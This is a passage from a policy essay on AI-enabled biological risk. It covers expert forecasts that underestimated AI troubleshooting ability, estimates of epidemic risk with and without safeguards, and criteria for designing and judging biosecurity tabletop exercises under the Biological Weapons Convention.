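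For biological weapons, people have tended to underestimate how fast AI's knowledge grows and, in at least one trial, to overestimate what beginners can do with it. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* shows the first error. The median respondent among its 46 specialists and 22 general forecasters expected AI to match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so.

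The study also shows how to combine a scenario with probabilities. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI gained several specified abilities, and fell back to 0.4 per cent if models also had safeguards and checks on DNA orders were compulsory. Over ten years, these chances come to roughly 3, 14 and 4 per cent. The estimates are opinions, and the experts may have misjudged the other abilities too, since one arrived years earlier than they expected. Still, delegates have a specific estimate to dispute, and can see which measures the experts thought would lower the risk.

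Montgomery and Nelson's advice therefore needs adjusting. They want scenario writers to change as little about the world as possible and, for example, to avoid AI methods that do not yet exist. A writer who followed this rule strictly in 2020 would have left out a chatbot that outperforms virologists, which existed by 2025. Their warning that organisations adopt AI slowly and imperfectly has proved more accurate. So a sensible scenario for 2030 would assume large advances in software and much slower changes in laboratories, ministries and treaties.

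The historical record doesn't settle the matter either. Wright cites a study of 269 reported uses of biological agents in the twentieth century, which found only five cases in which terrorists used or tried to use one. Only one of these harmed people, and nobody died. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism, accepts that the fears of the early 2000s exceeded what happened, but argues that AI has changed the situation. It finds the warnings more credible because they come from industry leaders rather than politicians. That is a weak reason, because industry leaders know their products but also have an interest in selling them and influencing regulation. Trials that measure what people can do with the tools are better evidence than who gives the warnings.

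### Do exercises change decisions?

Exercises clearly change some minds. Dark Winter's players told Congress how alarmed they were, and the federal government later paid RAND to run a national programme of public health exercises. But it is easier to prompt more exercises than to achieve other changes, which have come slowly. NTI asked for a better way to investigate the origins of outbreaks after its exercises in 2020, 2021 and 2022. Diplomats rehearsed Article VII of the BWC for a decade before negotiators provisionally agreed on text to make it usable, and the negotiations may have mattered more than the rehearsals.

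These histories can't show what would have happened without the exercises. A comparison could, at least for small decisions. Suppose 20 health ministries want to prepare for a request under Article VII. An organiser picks ten at random for a tabletop exercise and sends the other ten a written briefing. A year later, somebody checks whether each ministry has named the official who would draft the request and whether that official knows where to send it. If eight ministries in the exercise group pass both checks and three in the briefing group do, the exercise was probably worth its cost. If eight pass in each group, a briefing would be enough.

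### Tests of a sound exercise

A policymaker who receives a report on an exercise can check it without technical knowledge, for example by looking at whether the organisers used several scenarios. Montgomery and Nelson warn that a single scenario easily becomes the anchor for all later planning, and recommend including commonplace events along with exotic ones. For the BWC, organisers could run scenarios about a terrorist attack, a secret state programme and a false accusation, then keep the recommendations that help in more than one of them.

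The report should also state its assumptions and show what happens when the important ones change. Dark Winter's organisers could have printed the results for three infections per patient beside those for ten. An exercise on AI should specify what the tool can do, how skilled its users are, and whether anyone has demonstrated either. The report should also tell readers if the players could not have changed the outcome.

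At least one scenario should be a false alarm. A suspicious outbreak could be natural, or a laboratory that an AI system flags could be innocent. If every scenario involves an attack, officials never practise withdrawing an accusation, and in real life they are likely to face many more false alarms than attacks. The players shouldn't know in advance whether the threat is real.

Participants should include people who might reject the premise or be burdened by the response. For an exercise on access to biological AI tools, that means a sceptical virologist, a scientist who would have to pass the checks and a diplomat from a country that fears exclusion. The exercise's report should name the sponsor and record dissent, including the number of dissenters where possible.

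Finally, each recommendation needs a responsible party and a deadline, so that people can check whether it was carried out and learn from it if it wasn't. "Strengthen coordination" is too vague to check. A better recommendation would be "By June, the health and foreign ministries will decide which of them sends an Article VII request", because someone could call both ministries in July and find out whether they had decided.
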